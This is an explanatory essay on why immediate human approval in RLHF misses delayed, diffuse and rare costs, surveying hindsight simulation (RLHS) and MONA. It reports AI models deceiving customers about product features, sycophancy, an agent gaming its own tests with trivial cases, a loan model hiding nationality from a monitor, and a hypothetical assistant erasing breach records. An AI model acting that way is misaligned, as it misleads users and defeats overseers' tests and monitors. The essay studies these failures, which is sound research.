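# Why immediate human approval underweights delayed, diffuse and low-probability costs

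## How approval at delivery trains assistants, and three kinds of cost it can miss

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage. Continuing a passage is not the same as doing what somebody asks, so developers train the models a second time, relying heavily on human approval. People indicate whether they accept the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they accept more likely. An approval signal is any judgement or act that counts as acceptance, such as a comparison between two answers, a rating, a thumbs-up, an accepted edit, or a change merged into a program. The approver is whoever gives the signal.

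People usually approve an assistant's work at delivery or within hours of it. Some costs of the work appear later, fall on someone else, or occur so rarely that most approvers never encounter one. Researchers disagree about how much of this approvers miss at delivery, and about the remedy.

### From a judgement to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which mostly continued text, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Laboratories have since changed many parts of the method, but the original steps are still the easiest place to start.

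OpenAI hired about 40 annotators, people paid to judge AI outputs who normally do not live with the consequences. The annotators first wrote sample answers, which the model learned to imitate. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, an annotator ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred output.

Those pairs train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over all the pairs:

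loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the output the annotator preferred, y_l the other output, r the reward model's score, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two outputs' scores determines the probability that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring one. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the gap is 1, and about 95% when the gap is 3. The annotators agreed with one another in roughly 73% of cases, so the reward model learned from fairly noisy data.

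The assistant then responds to prompts, the reward model scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI added a penalty for moving far from the earlier version of the model, which was trained by imitation, because a measure tends to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once someone optimises it (Goodhart's law).

In Ouyang and colleagues' set-up, a training episode consists of one prompt, one output and one score, and it ends with that score. It has no step in which anyone runs the code, sends the letter or complains a month later, so nothing that happens after the judgement can change the reward.

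Annotators can think ahead, and OpenAI at first asked them to, by having them mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". The team dropped the question because it "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". It replaced it with narrower questions that annotators could answer from the text alone, such as whether the output denigrates a protected group, contains sexual or violent content, or would be out of place coming from a customer assistant. Annotators had written some of the prompts themselves, but most came from customers, whose intent the annotators had to guess. One team's decision in 2022 is limited evidence, particularly because many of these prompts came from a testing page where nobody could tell what the customer wanted the output for. Someone who judges code written for a stated purpose has more to go on.

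### Who approves, and how soon

Companies also collect approval from the people who use their products, most simply through a rating button. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributed the failure to several changes that together had weakened the main reward signal. A few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had conceded that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users, unlike annotators, live with the consequences of an answer, but they click before most of those consequences arrive.

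A user's behaviour can replace the feedback button as the signal of approval. Cursor is a code editor with AI built in, and its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains the principle with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model does best to show one only when it estimates that p is above 0.25. The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather data for the next round of training.

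Accepting a suggestion takes seconds. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of this method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer has not pressed the key to accept it within ten seconds. The reward does not depend on whether the accepted line was any good in the following month.

Users have slightly longer to judge larger pieces of work. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, edits whole projects on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it typically receives the user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. The company turns these reactions into rewards and can release an improved version about every five hours. The team also tracks whether Composer's edits persist in the user's code, and reports a rise of 2.28% after this training. Persistence is closer to a measure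 of consequences, but the team uses it to compare versions and does not say that it is part of the reward, or how long an edit must survive to count.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension to test how people's judgements of chatbot conversations change with time. It asked users to rate a conversation straight away, and again when an email on the same matter arrived, on average 44 hours later. Users rated 71 conversations twice. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 of these and fell in 32 of the 40. One participant had passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence, then heard from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

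The study had only eight participants, and most of the conversations it captured were about homework. Of the five reported dimensions, only trust showed a statistically significant shift, and only narrowly (p = .045). An email also doesn't prove that anyone had acted on the advice. The result is only a hint that early and late ratings differ, and two days is a short wait by the standards of software.

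### Approval among other signals

Approval is one of several things that shape a modern assistant. For programming in particular, developers also rely heavily on automatic tests, small programs that check whether code does what it should. In the coding stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, the model earns 1.0 if its finished work passes every test and 0.0 otherwise, with no person or AI judge involved. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, but also uses the live reactions of users. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", a phrase that can cover the preferences of people and of other models.

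Tests alone do not close the gap. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, compares four sources of reward for coding agents: tests, judges that score against a list of criteria or try out the finished page, user feedback, and automated evaluators that inspect a whole codebase. It describes tests as using few resources and being fairly hard to fool, but covering "only a thin layer of intent". A test for a login page checks that the right password opens the account and the wrong one does not. Unless somebody adds further tests, the testing won't show how hard the code will be to change next year.

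The same team calls users "the most faithful verifiers" because they know what they wanted and judge the result by whether it is useful to them. This argument is persuasive for present benefits but weaker for costs that users experience later or not at all.

### Delayed, diffuse and low-probability costs

A delayed cost arises after the approver has given the approval signal. The standard example is technical debt in software, which is future work that a programmer creates by taking a quicker route now. Suppose a programmer copies the code that checks passwords into five files instead of writing it once and calling it from each. The feature works today, but every later change to the password rules requires five edits, and sooner or later someone forgets one. Taking on technical debt can be sensible if the person who decides has some idea of how much work it will create later. A latent defect,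 which is a fault present at delivery that has not yet shown itself, also produces delayed costs, but nobody chose to take them on.

Delayed costs can also be non-technical. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, use "alignment myopia" to mean focusing narrowly on immediate preferences, with too little attention to longer-term consequences. One of their examples is a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Their paper is a perspective piece that draws on other people's findings and presents no new data, and they do not blame training methods alone for the harms they list.

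A diffuse cost is spread over people other than the approver, each of whom bears a little. Denton and colleagues point to evidence that AI help pushes many writers towards the same ideas. Each writer may be pleased with the draft, but readers in general lose variety. In software, diffuse costs often fall on maintainers, the people, many of them unpaid, who review changes to an open-source project and keep it working. Spending ten minutes on one confused bug report is a small burden, but it becomes a large one when several hundred users each send a report like that.

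A low-probability cost is a large loss that occurs in a small share of cases, such as the damage done when an attacker finds a security hole in code. Most people who approve code with such a hole will never see any sign that approving it was a mistake.

These categories overlap. A breach of a shop's customer database is rare, comes months after delivery, and does much of its damage to the customers. Anyone adding up the costs has to count each loss only once, under whichever category is convenient.

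### Two patches for one login page

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an assistant for a login feature. The assistant could deliver either of two patches (sets of changes to existing code). Patch A looks polished and has every option the owner mentioned, but it duplicates code and uses an open-source library in a way its maintainers never intended. Patch B is plainer and tidier. The figures are invented and can be read in any unit of money.

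| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit now | 100 | 80 |
| Later maintenance | 60 | 15 |
| Cost to outside maintainers | 20 | 5 |
| Chance of a breach | 1% | 0.1% |
| Loss if a breach occurs | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Net value | −20 | 56 |

The bottom row follows from a general formula:

net value = b − d − e − p × L

where b is the benefit now, d the later costs, e the costs to others, p the probability of the rare loss and L its size. For Patch A this gives 100 − 60 − 20 − (0.01 × 4,000) = −20, and for Patch B 80 − 15 − 5 − (0.001 × 4,000) = 56.

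An approver who sees only the present benefit compares 100 with 80 and picks A. In RLHF, that choice becomes another training pair in which A is preferred, and the reward model learns to score work like A above work like B. A reward based on tests alone would not correct this, because both patches let customers log in and so both earn 1.0.

In the example, two of the three hidden costs are each large enough to change the choice. If the approver also considers only later maintenance, A falls to 40 and B to 65, so the approver would choose B. Considering only the expected cost of a breach also favors B, by 76 to 60. Considering only the burden on outside maintainers still favors A, by 80 to 75. An owner who bore the whole loss from any breach and didn't care about the outside maintainers would value A at 0 and B at 61. This owner therefore has selfish reasons to want B, and picks A either for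 lack of information or out of present bias, the extra weight people give to what happens now. With other figures, the owner's interest and everyone else's could conflict.

Looking back on the result would not alert most owners to Patch A's breach risk. In 99 cases out of 100, the patch leads to no breach and is worth +20 after all the other costs, so they would see a modest success. In the remaining case, it is worth −3,980.

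There are four main views on what to do about approvals like this one. The first is to collect the judgement that trains the assistant only after the approver has seen the output's consequences, in reality or in simulation. The second is to keep the judgement at delivery but give the approver more time, better tools and AI critics that point out faults such as the duplicated code in Patch A. The third is to count the costs that fall on others, because maintainers and customers don't give the approval and even a perfectly informed approver may ignore those costs. The fourth is to respect the user's own discounting of later costs, because an owner who needs the shop open by Friday, and knows what the repairs will cost, may have good reason to take Patch A.

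## The view that feedback should wait until the consequences are known

When the shop owner approves Patch A at delivery, the patch has not yet caused any repairs or a breach, so the owner's opinion of its worth is largely a guess about the next year or two. Some researchers conclude that developers ask for the judgement too early. If developers waited, or showed the owner what was likely to follow, the owner would only have to judge the outcome, which is much easier than predicting it.

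*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, states this view most fully. An early abstract proposed "simply delaying human feedback", but putting people through real consequences to train a model is slow and sometimes unethical. *RLHS* therefore simulates the consequences and shows them to whoever gives the feedback. The final version appeared in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

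### A forecast that the assistant can influence

Random errors in people's predictions would mostly average out over many judgements. Liang and colleagues worry about an error that does not, because the approver's forecast depends partly on what the assistant said. An assistant that is rewarded when the approver expects good results can increase its reward by being more useful or by making the approver more optimistic, and the second is often easier.

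To make this precise, they separate the conversation from the period afterwards in which the user acts on it. The user's utility is a sum over that later period:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

Here r₀, r₁ and so on measure how good each step is for the user, N is the number of steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. There are two ways to estimate this utility when the conversation ends:

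foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

The variable s is the state of the world, such as the features a television has, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the expected utility if the world is in state s and the user acts as z leads them to. The user's belief about the world is b(s | z). A world model predicts what follows from a given situation. P(s | w) is its estimate of the state of the world, and w is its internal state.

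Foresight feedback rests on the approver's own prediction of the consequences, while hindsight feedback is given after the approver has seen real or simulated consequences. In the foresight value, z determines both what the user does and what the user believes will come of it. In the hindsight value, it determines only what the user does. The assistant's words change z, so the assistant can raise the foresight value either by leading the user to a better decision or by giving the user a false picture of the world. A false picture raises the hindsight value only if it happens to produce a better decision.

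Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three sets on sale has it. Score buying the cheapest suitable set as 1, buying an unsuitable set as −1 and buying nothing as 0. If the assistant is honest, the customer buys nothing, so the expected and actual scores are both 0. If the assistant claims that one of the sets has 8K, the customer buys it expecting a score of 1 and gets −1. Training on foresight feedback, which uses the expected score, therefore favors the lie, while training on hindsight feedback favors honesty because it uses the actual score. Liang and colleagues give an example like this, in which their model trained on immediate feedback told the customer that two of the three sets had 8K, and the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

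A world model can also be wrong, but the team argues that developers can keep its errors from depending on what the assistant said by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. A world model that overrates televisions in general will distort the feedback somewhat, but it gives the assistant no reason to lie about a particular television. By this argument, even the assistant's own model can safely serve as the world model.

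*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the premise in a different way. It argues that people who compare two unfinished pieces of behaviour imagine how each will continue, and can prefer one before either has brought any benefit. If that is right, training methods that treat a preference as a record of benefits already received rest on a false assumption.

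### The simulated shop

In each round of training, a language model plays a customer who asks a chatbot about three options, reasons about the conversation, and then chooses one option or none. The world model supplies the outcome, such as whether the purchased item meets the customer's requirement. After that, an evaluator, also a language model, compares the service of two shops and names the better one. With "partial hindsight" the evaluator sees limited information about the outcome, as a real buyer might, and with "oracle hindsight" it sees everything. The comparison models are trained on immediate feedback, which the evaluator gives without seeing any outcome.

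The team used these comparisons to train the assistant in two main ways. One used a reward model and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The other, direct preference optimization (DPO), trained the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The experiments simulated three settings, which were shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each had ten categories, such as televisions or laptops, and every option had a price and eight features. Each feature was listed as present, listed as absent or left unspecified. The chatbot saw the full descriptions, and the customer had to ask it about them. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models from Meta with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The much larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the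 evaluator and the world model. Each setting supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

The team also measured how well the customer had really done. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys something that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. The following example is a published case in which the customer needs 8K and would like to pay as little as possible.

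| Choice | Price | 8K resolution | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Option B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| Option C | $1,438 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| No purchase | – | – | 0 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback correctly told the customer that A and C had 8K. It then recommended B as the most affordable set with 8K, a claim its information did not support. The customer bought B, apparently saving $428 compared with C, and had reason to be pleased at the time, but the score was −1. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended C, for a score of 1.

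The same thing happened on average. When the team trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. Customers would have done better to ignore the chatbot and buy nothing, which scores 0. With partial hindsight, average utility was 0.18. Even a perfect adviser could not average 1, because sometimes no option is suitable. With DPO, average utility was −0.51 for immediate feedback and 0.18 for partial hindsight.

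The team then replaced the large world model with the assistant's own, less accurate one. Utility under PPO was 0.12, close to the 0.18 from the large model given the uncertainty in both figures. This supports the claim that a mediocre simulator is good enough, at least for simulating whether a product has a feature.

Some of the effect carried over to tasks outside the shop. On questions that test whether a model can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3-8B was right 57% of the time before either kind of training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training with hindsight. Differences on a test of sycophancy were smaller.

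### When people learned what they had bought

No person had judged anything up to this point, but Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies. In each of ten shopping cases, ten people talked to one version of Llama-3-8B and ten others talked to a second version, both trained with DPO. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose to keep or return the item.

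| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

The gap of 0.05 in the top row is well within the noise for groups of this size, so ratings at the point of purchase could not be used to tell the two chatbots apart, although one of them was doing its customers considerable harm. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the team found no significant correlation between a person's first rating and how well that person had done (p = 0.47).

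This is good evidence that approval at delivery can carry almost no information about consequences, but weaker evidence about how often that happens. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes, and none of them bought a television with their own money or lived with one afterwards. The "consequence" was an on-screen message about whether the product met the requirement, which is also the kind of outcome used in the hindsight training. The comparison chatbot had learned from approval alone in this task, whereas commercial developers combine approval with tests and other signals.

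Using an AI evaluator in training raises a separate doubt about whether its judgments match people's. In another study, the team asked 30 people per case which of two shops they preferred, again for ten cases, and the AI's choice matched the majority every time. Its purchasing decisions matched people's in 95% of cases. The ten matches are some reassurance, although a judge that agreed with people only three-quarters of the time would still match all ten in about one attempt in eighteen. Whether a television has a required feature is also one of the easiest things to agree on.

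### Asking real users again

Other researchers would rather wait for the consequences than simulate them. Denton and colleagues, at Google, want developers to collect signals over conversations, days, months and years. Their argument about alignment myopia covers costs that a simulation of a single answer would miss. For example, people who use AI to get past a gap in their skills can come to feel competent without learning much. A student might receive fifty clear explanations, each of which deserves a good rating even in hindsight, and still be unable to solve the fifty-first problem alone.

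They also describe how companies that run recommender systems, which choose what to show people on video and social media sites, have already tried longer horizons. These systems originally optimised for clicks and likes. Companies later moved to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back, which people also do when they have an addictive habit. The software equivalent might be to reward an assistant when its code stays in a project for a year, but code can stay because people are afraid to change it as well as because it is good.

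Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that developers optimise at least one widely available, user-selected mode for long-term well-being. Users who agree would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use them for evaluation, and would train on them only after checking that the answers measure something real.

The proposal includes three kinds of training signal. The cheapest is to score single answers for qualities that psychologists associate with later well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A more expensive option is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by their results and prefer those that lead to less regret, which requires collecting results over time.

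Anderson and colleagues exclude coding from this view because they consider immediate preference a reasonable objective for programming, summarising and retrieval, where users can judge success at once. That seems right for a script that somebody runs once and deletes, but it is hard to accept for the login page, which must still work, and still be possible to change, long after the owner has approved it.

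Both papers argue for later feedback, but neither reports its own experiment. Gebreegziabher and colleagues do have data from the eight-person study, in which trust in chatbot answers tended to fall after about two days. Their browser extension treated an email as related to an earlier conversation if the two fell under the same subject and shared at least about half of their combined vocabulary. The extension tracked nine subjects, including shopping, travel and homework, but classed coding as "other", so it did not follow up conversations about code.

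Interviews suggested several reasons for the revised ratings. Some participants had tried the advice, and others had checked an answer against another source. One participant who followed a chatbot's recipe needed YouTube to get through the confusing parts and found the meal disappointing. Ratings could also rise. After discussing a school project with the chatbot, one participant read several papers and then raised its scores for relevance and accuracy.

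The team acknowledges that it cannot separate better judgement from hindsight bias, the tendency to see a result as obvious once it is known. It did not measure whether the advice had actually worked. The repeated questions may also have made people more critical, and one participant said that they had. A later rating is therefore not necessarily more accurate. The shopping study is stronger on this point because it included an independent measure of how well the customer did.

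### Late results and rare losses

Waiting for consequences fits poorly with how fast developers now work. Cursor releases a new version of its coding agent about every five hours. If the problems caused by a careless patch took six months to appear, Cursor could have released more than 800 further versions by then. Feedback on the old version might still be useful, but much of it would concern behaviors the current version no longer has.

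Later outcomes are also hard to trace to a particular model behaviour because, as Denton and colleagues point out, people encounter AI alongside many other influences. In reinforcement learning this is called the credit-assignment problem. The later and rarer the reward, the harder it is to tell which of many earlier actions earned it. If customers can't log in next March, the fault may lie with the assistant's patch, a later edit, a library update or the hosting company. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups could be noisy and encourage surveillance. They reply that engagement and retention, which developers optimise now, also shape people's lives, and that nobody audits the effect.

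Simulation removes the wait, but rare losses are a problem for it. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much an evaluator can miss by looking only N steps ahead. Comparing two assistants' results, the error is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst that can happen in a single step. Take γ = 0.9. If the best and worst differ by 1, looking 50 steps ahead leaves an error of at most 0.05. If a single step can bring a loss of 4,000, like the breach in the login example, the same 50 steps leave room for an error of about 186, more than the whole present benefit of either patch. The proof also assumes that the evaluator sees correctly what happened in those steps.

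Feedback on simulated outcomes can still favor the wrong patch even when the simulator gets every probability right. On present benefit and breach risk alone, Patch B beats Patch A by 76 to 60. But if the owner sees one simulated future for each patch and picks the one that turned out better, A wins 99% of the time, because it usually escapes a breach and then provides 100 against B's 80. The comparison records which patch won, but not by how much. A reward model trained on such comparisons would learn to score A about 4.6 points above B, although B is the better choice.

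Developers could avoid this by showing the owner the average of many futures or by stating the odds. The issue did not arise with the televisions, because a set either met the requirement or did not, and the worst possible result was −1.

Costs to other people are left out for a simpler reason. *RLHS* defines utility as the user's own, and the evaluator stands in for the user. However long the shop owner waits, the owner will not experience the cost of 20 that Patch A imposes on outside maintainers. A developer could also simulate the maintainers and ask for their verdict, but any improvement would come mainly from changing who gives the feedback, not when they give it.

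### How good the simulator has to be

Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as world models do, but concede that a simple query to a model may not capture complicated processes with many stages. *EHRWorld* (2026) gives some reason for caution about long simulations. It tested whether language models could predict a patient's whole hospital stay. General-purpose models drifted further from reality as the simulation went on, and making them larger did not reliably fix this. Models trained to answer medical questions struggled too. A world model built for the task was considerably more stable, so the problem may be solvable, but someone would first have to build an equivalent model for the whole life of a software project.

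Some of the error will remain no matter what anyone builds. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that predicts how people respond to recommended items. The paper attributes 48% of 200 manually reviewed wrong predictions to chance or to circumstances the model could not observe.

The way developers train a simulator also matters, particularly for rare events. One option is to show people two simulated outcomes and ask which looks more realistic. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tested feedback of this type, using the formula that turns comparisons into scores in RLHF. Training on comparisons moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of an initially accurate model's probability onto outcomes that the reference distribution ruled out, while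 training on actual outcomes moved no more than 1.4 points. A simulator with errors as large as those from the comparisons would be useless for telling a 1% risk of a breach from a 0.1% risk.

The size of the assistants in *RLHS* is another reason for caution. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are very small by current standards. The experiments don't show whether a stronger model would deceive customers more skilfully when approval is the only reward, or would have had enough other training to resist doing so.

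The central argument is also weaker for software than for shopping. In the shopping case, the simulator doesn't need to read the assistant's recommendation, because what the assistant says about a television doesn't change the television's resolution. The assistant can therefore influence the simulated outcome only through what the customer buys. With a patch, the assistant's output is itself what may fail. The simulator has to read the code to predict next year's repairs, so the assistant can earn reward by writing code that the simulator wrongly predicts will last. Running the code for a year would avoid this problem but delay the feedback, and an assistant rewarded for real results might learn to get them by means nobody would have approved. A simulator that reads the patch and tells the owner what may go wrong is, in practice, very close to an AI reviewer.

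## The view that approvers should be better equipped, not replaced by outcomes

If an AI reviewer reads Patch A and warns the owner about the duplicated code, nobody has to wait a year for repairs to reveal the problem. The owner still approves at delivery based on a forecast, but the forecast is better informed. Some researchers want developers to improve approval in this way, with more time, explanations and tools, and to keep later results out of the reward altogether. Their main reason is safety, because an assistant rewarded for results may find ways of getting them that nobody understands.

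### The rating an overseer would give after long thought

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Before acting, such an agent estimates how its overseer (the approver) would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one version, the imagined overseer has a few hours to decide. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a later restatement, defines the target as how good the operator would consider the action to be "upon reflection".

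A reward model in RLHF also predicts approval, but the approval is what annotators give under ordinary working conditions. Christiano's approach suggests predicting how someone with more time and information would answer, even on questions like the one about harm that OpenAI dropped. A developer might pay programmers to spend an afternoon on each of a few hundred patches, then train a model to predict their verdicts.

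Christiano accepted that such an agent would miss some good actions. In chess, for example, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, which are not always the best ones. But he expected mistakes in the set-up to do less harm. An overseer who rates carelessly gets a half-hearted agent, whereas an agent with the wrong goal may pursue that goal competently and have a motive to hide the error.

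The ratings also have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and expects its overseer to know whether the bridge will collapse. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −100, the expected rating for crossing falls to −0.01, so the agent takes the detour.

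Feedback based on a single simulated future favors Patch A for the same reason. An approver who judges beforehand and knows the odds always picks Patch B. Judging beforehand can therefore account for rare losses better than judging by the result, as long as the approver is told the odds.

### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a related training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour its designers would not want if they understood it. MONA deals only with multi-step hacks, which require at least two steps.

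Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its own:

ordinary credit for step i = rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA credit for step i = immediate rewardᵢ + approvalᵢ

Here rᵢ is the reward at step i, and γ again makes later rewards count for less. The approval is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what follows, of how much the step improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only through steps the overseer considers promising.

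Later rewards add nothing to the credit for the current step, so training gives the agent no reason to use that step to make a later evaluation easier to pass. But the agent still has a reason to make the current step look better than it is, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. MONA therefore cannot prevent sycophancy, which takes only one step. MONA would have changed nothing in InstructGPT's training, where episodes were already one step long. It matters for agents that take many steps, such as those that write and test whole programs.

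### An agent that writes its own tests

In one of the team's three experiments, an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fairly small Google model from 2024, did two-step programming tasks.

First, the agent read a problem in plain language and wrote ten tests for it, each giving an input and the correct output. A fixed copy of the same model then graded the tests. A test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The scoring deliberately excluded coverage, meaning how much of the problem the tests checked.

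Second, the agent saw its own tests and wrote the program. Its reward was the share of those tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. This reward counted ten times as much as the first. The team kept 10 to 20 reliable tests for each problem out of training and used them to check whether the programs really worked.

Suppose the agent can write either ten varied tests, seven of which its program will pass, or ten trivial tests, all of which it will pass. Both sets are correct, so both earn 0.1 at the first step. Leaving aside discounting and the penalty for length, ordinary training credits the varied tests with 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and the trivial ones with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so it pushes the agent towards trivial tests. MONA credits both sets with 0.1, so it doesn't push the agent towards either.

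The team trained agents both ways with exactly the same rewards, repeating each method ten times. After 300 to 400 training steps both kinds of agent were programming better, but the tests from ordinary training were already narrower. One problem asked for a program to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested it only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent included sentences, single letters and a text made only of spaces. (Both agents also got some of the expected answers wrong.)

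By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned whatever list it received, unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function, which takes eight more characters and so lowers the reward by 0.016. Later, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a fixed answer. On average, ordinary training earned more of the reward that the team was optimising, but its programs did worse on the reliable tests.

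This is convincing evidence that carrying rewards backwards can cause the problem, because nothing else differed between the two methods. It is weaker evidence about far-sighted approval. The grading did not require good coverage, so the MONA agent's broader tests probably came from habits the model already had and kept through training. The team had also told the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

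The agent could still cheat in one step by looking at its tests and writing a program that listed the ten expected answers. The penalty for long code discouraged this, but MONA did not.

### Why a good result may not be reassuring

The case against rewarding long-run outcomes starts from reinforcement learning's ability to find good strategies that experts don't recognize. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but proved brilliant. Because the rules of Go define winning exactly, a baffling move that wins is a good move. Outside games, a baffling strategy that earns high reward may be brilliant, or it may exploit a mistake in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people will not always be able to tell which.

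Suppose a developer rewards a coding assistant when its customers report no security breach for a year. The assistant could earn the reward by writing secure code, or by making a series of edits that gradually remove the records a customer needs to notice a breach. A reviewer might approve each of those edits as a way to save storage. The same thing could happen with any outcome measure that the assistant's earlier steps can influence.

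Adding a monitor may only teach the agent to evade it, as the team's loan experiment illustrates. A model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Another model penalised any hint of nationality in the summary.

With ordinary training, the model learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model described her as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was Welsh, but "very little disposable income" when the team changed only her nationality, to English. The monitor hardly ever objected. The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as an agent can without using that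 information.

Two assumptions connect these experiments to the wider argument: that people can judge a single step more reliably than a long sequence, and that one-step hacks usually do less damage. Both seem reasonable for an agent that might tamper with its own evaluation, but the first is weaker for technical debt. A sensible reviewer might allow a small change that copies a password check into a second file, but by the fifth copy the duplication causes trouble. MONA gives the assistant no incentive to plan that accumulation, but won't prevent it unless the reviewer looks at the whole project.

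### Whether outcomes may enter the reward

Supporters of hindsight feedback also want an assistant's training to reflect the future, but they differ from Farquhar and colleagues on what an approver may look at. *RLHS*, for example, lets the evaluator see simulated consequences. Under MONA, the overseer may spend weeks predicting consequences, commission research or ask the assistant to explain itself, but must not base the approval on what actually followed.

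MONA's ban covers only results that arrive through later steps, so a reward can still depend on an action's immediate results. In the programming experiment, for example, the second reward came from running the program, which is an immediate result of the step that wrote it.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The examples apply them to the login page.

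| How the overseer judges a step | Example for Patch A |
|---|---|
| Predict whether it would help the overseer finish the job | Ask whether the owner's own programmer could build on the patch |
| Predict how useful it will be if the assistant continues | Ask whether the assistant could build on it |
| Rely on a better predictor | Commission a security review |
| Finish the job in a simulator and see the result | Have the programmer maintain a simulated shop for a year |
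| Let the assistant finish it in a simulator | Have the assistant maintain the simulated shop |
| Let the assistant finish it in reality | Wait a year and count the repairs |

The team expects that the second method will often be the right one, because people can usually judge a plan more easily than they can produce one. The last method is ordinary reinforcement learning. *RLHS* is closest to the fourth, since a simulated customer, not the assistant, acts on the advice.

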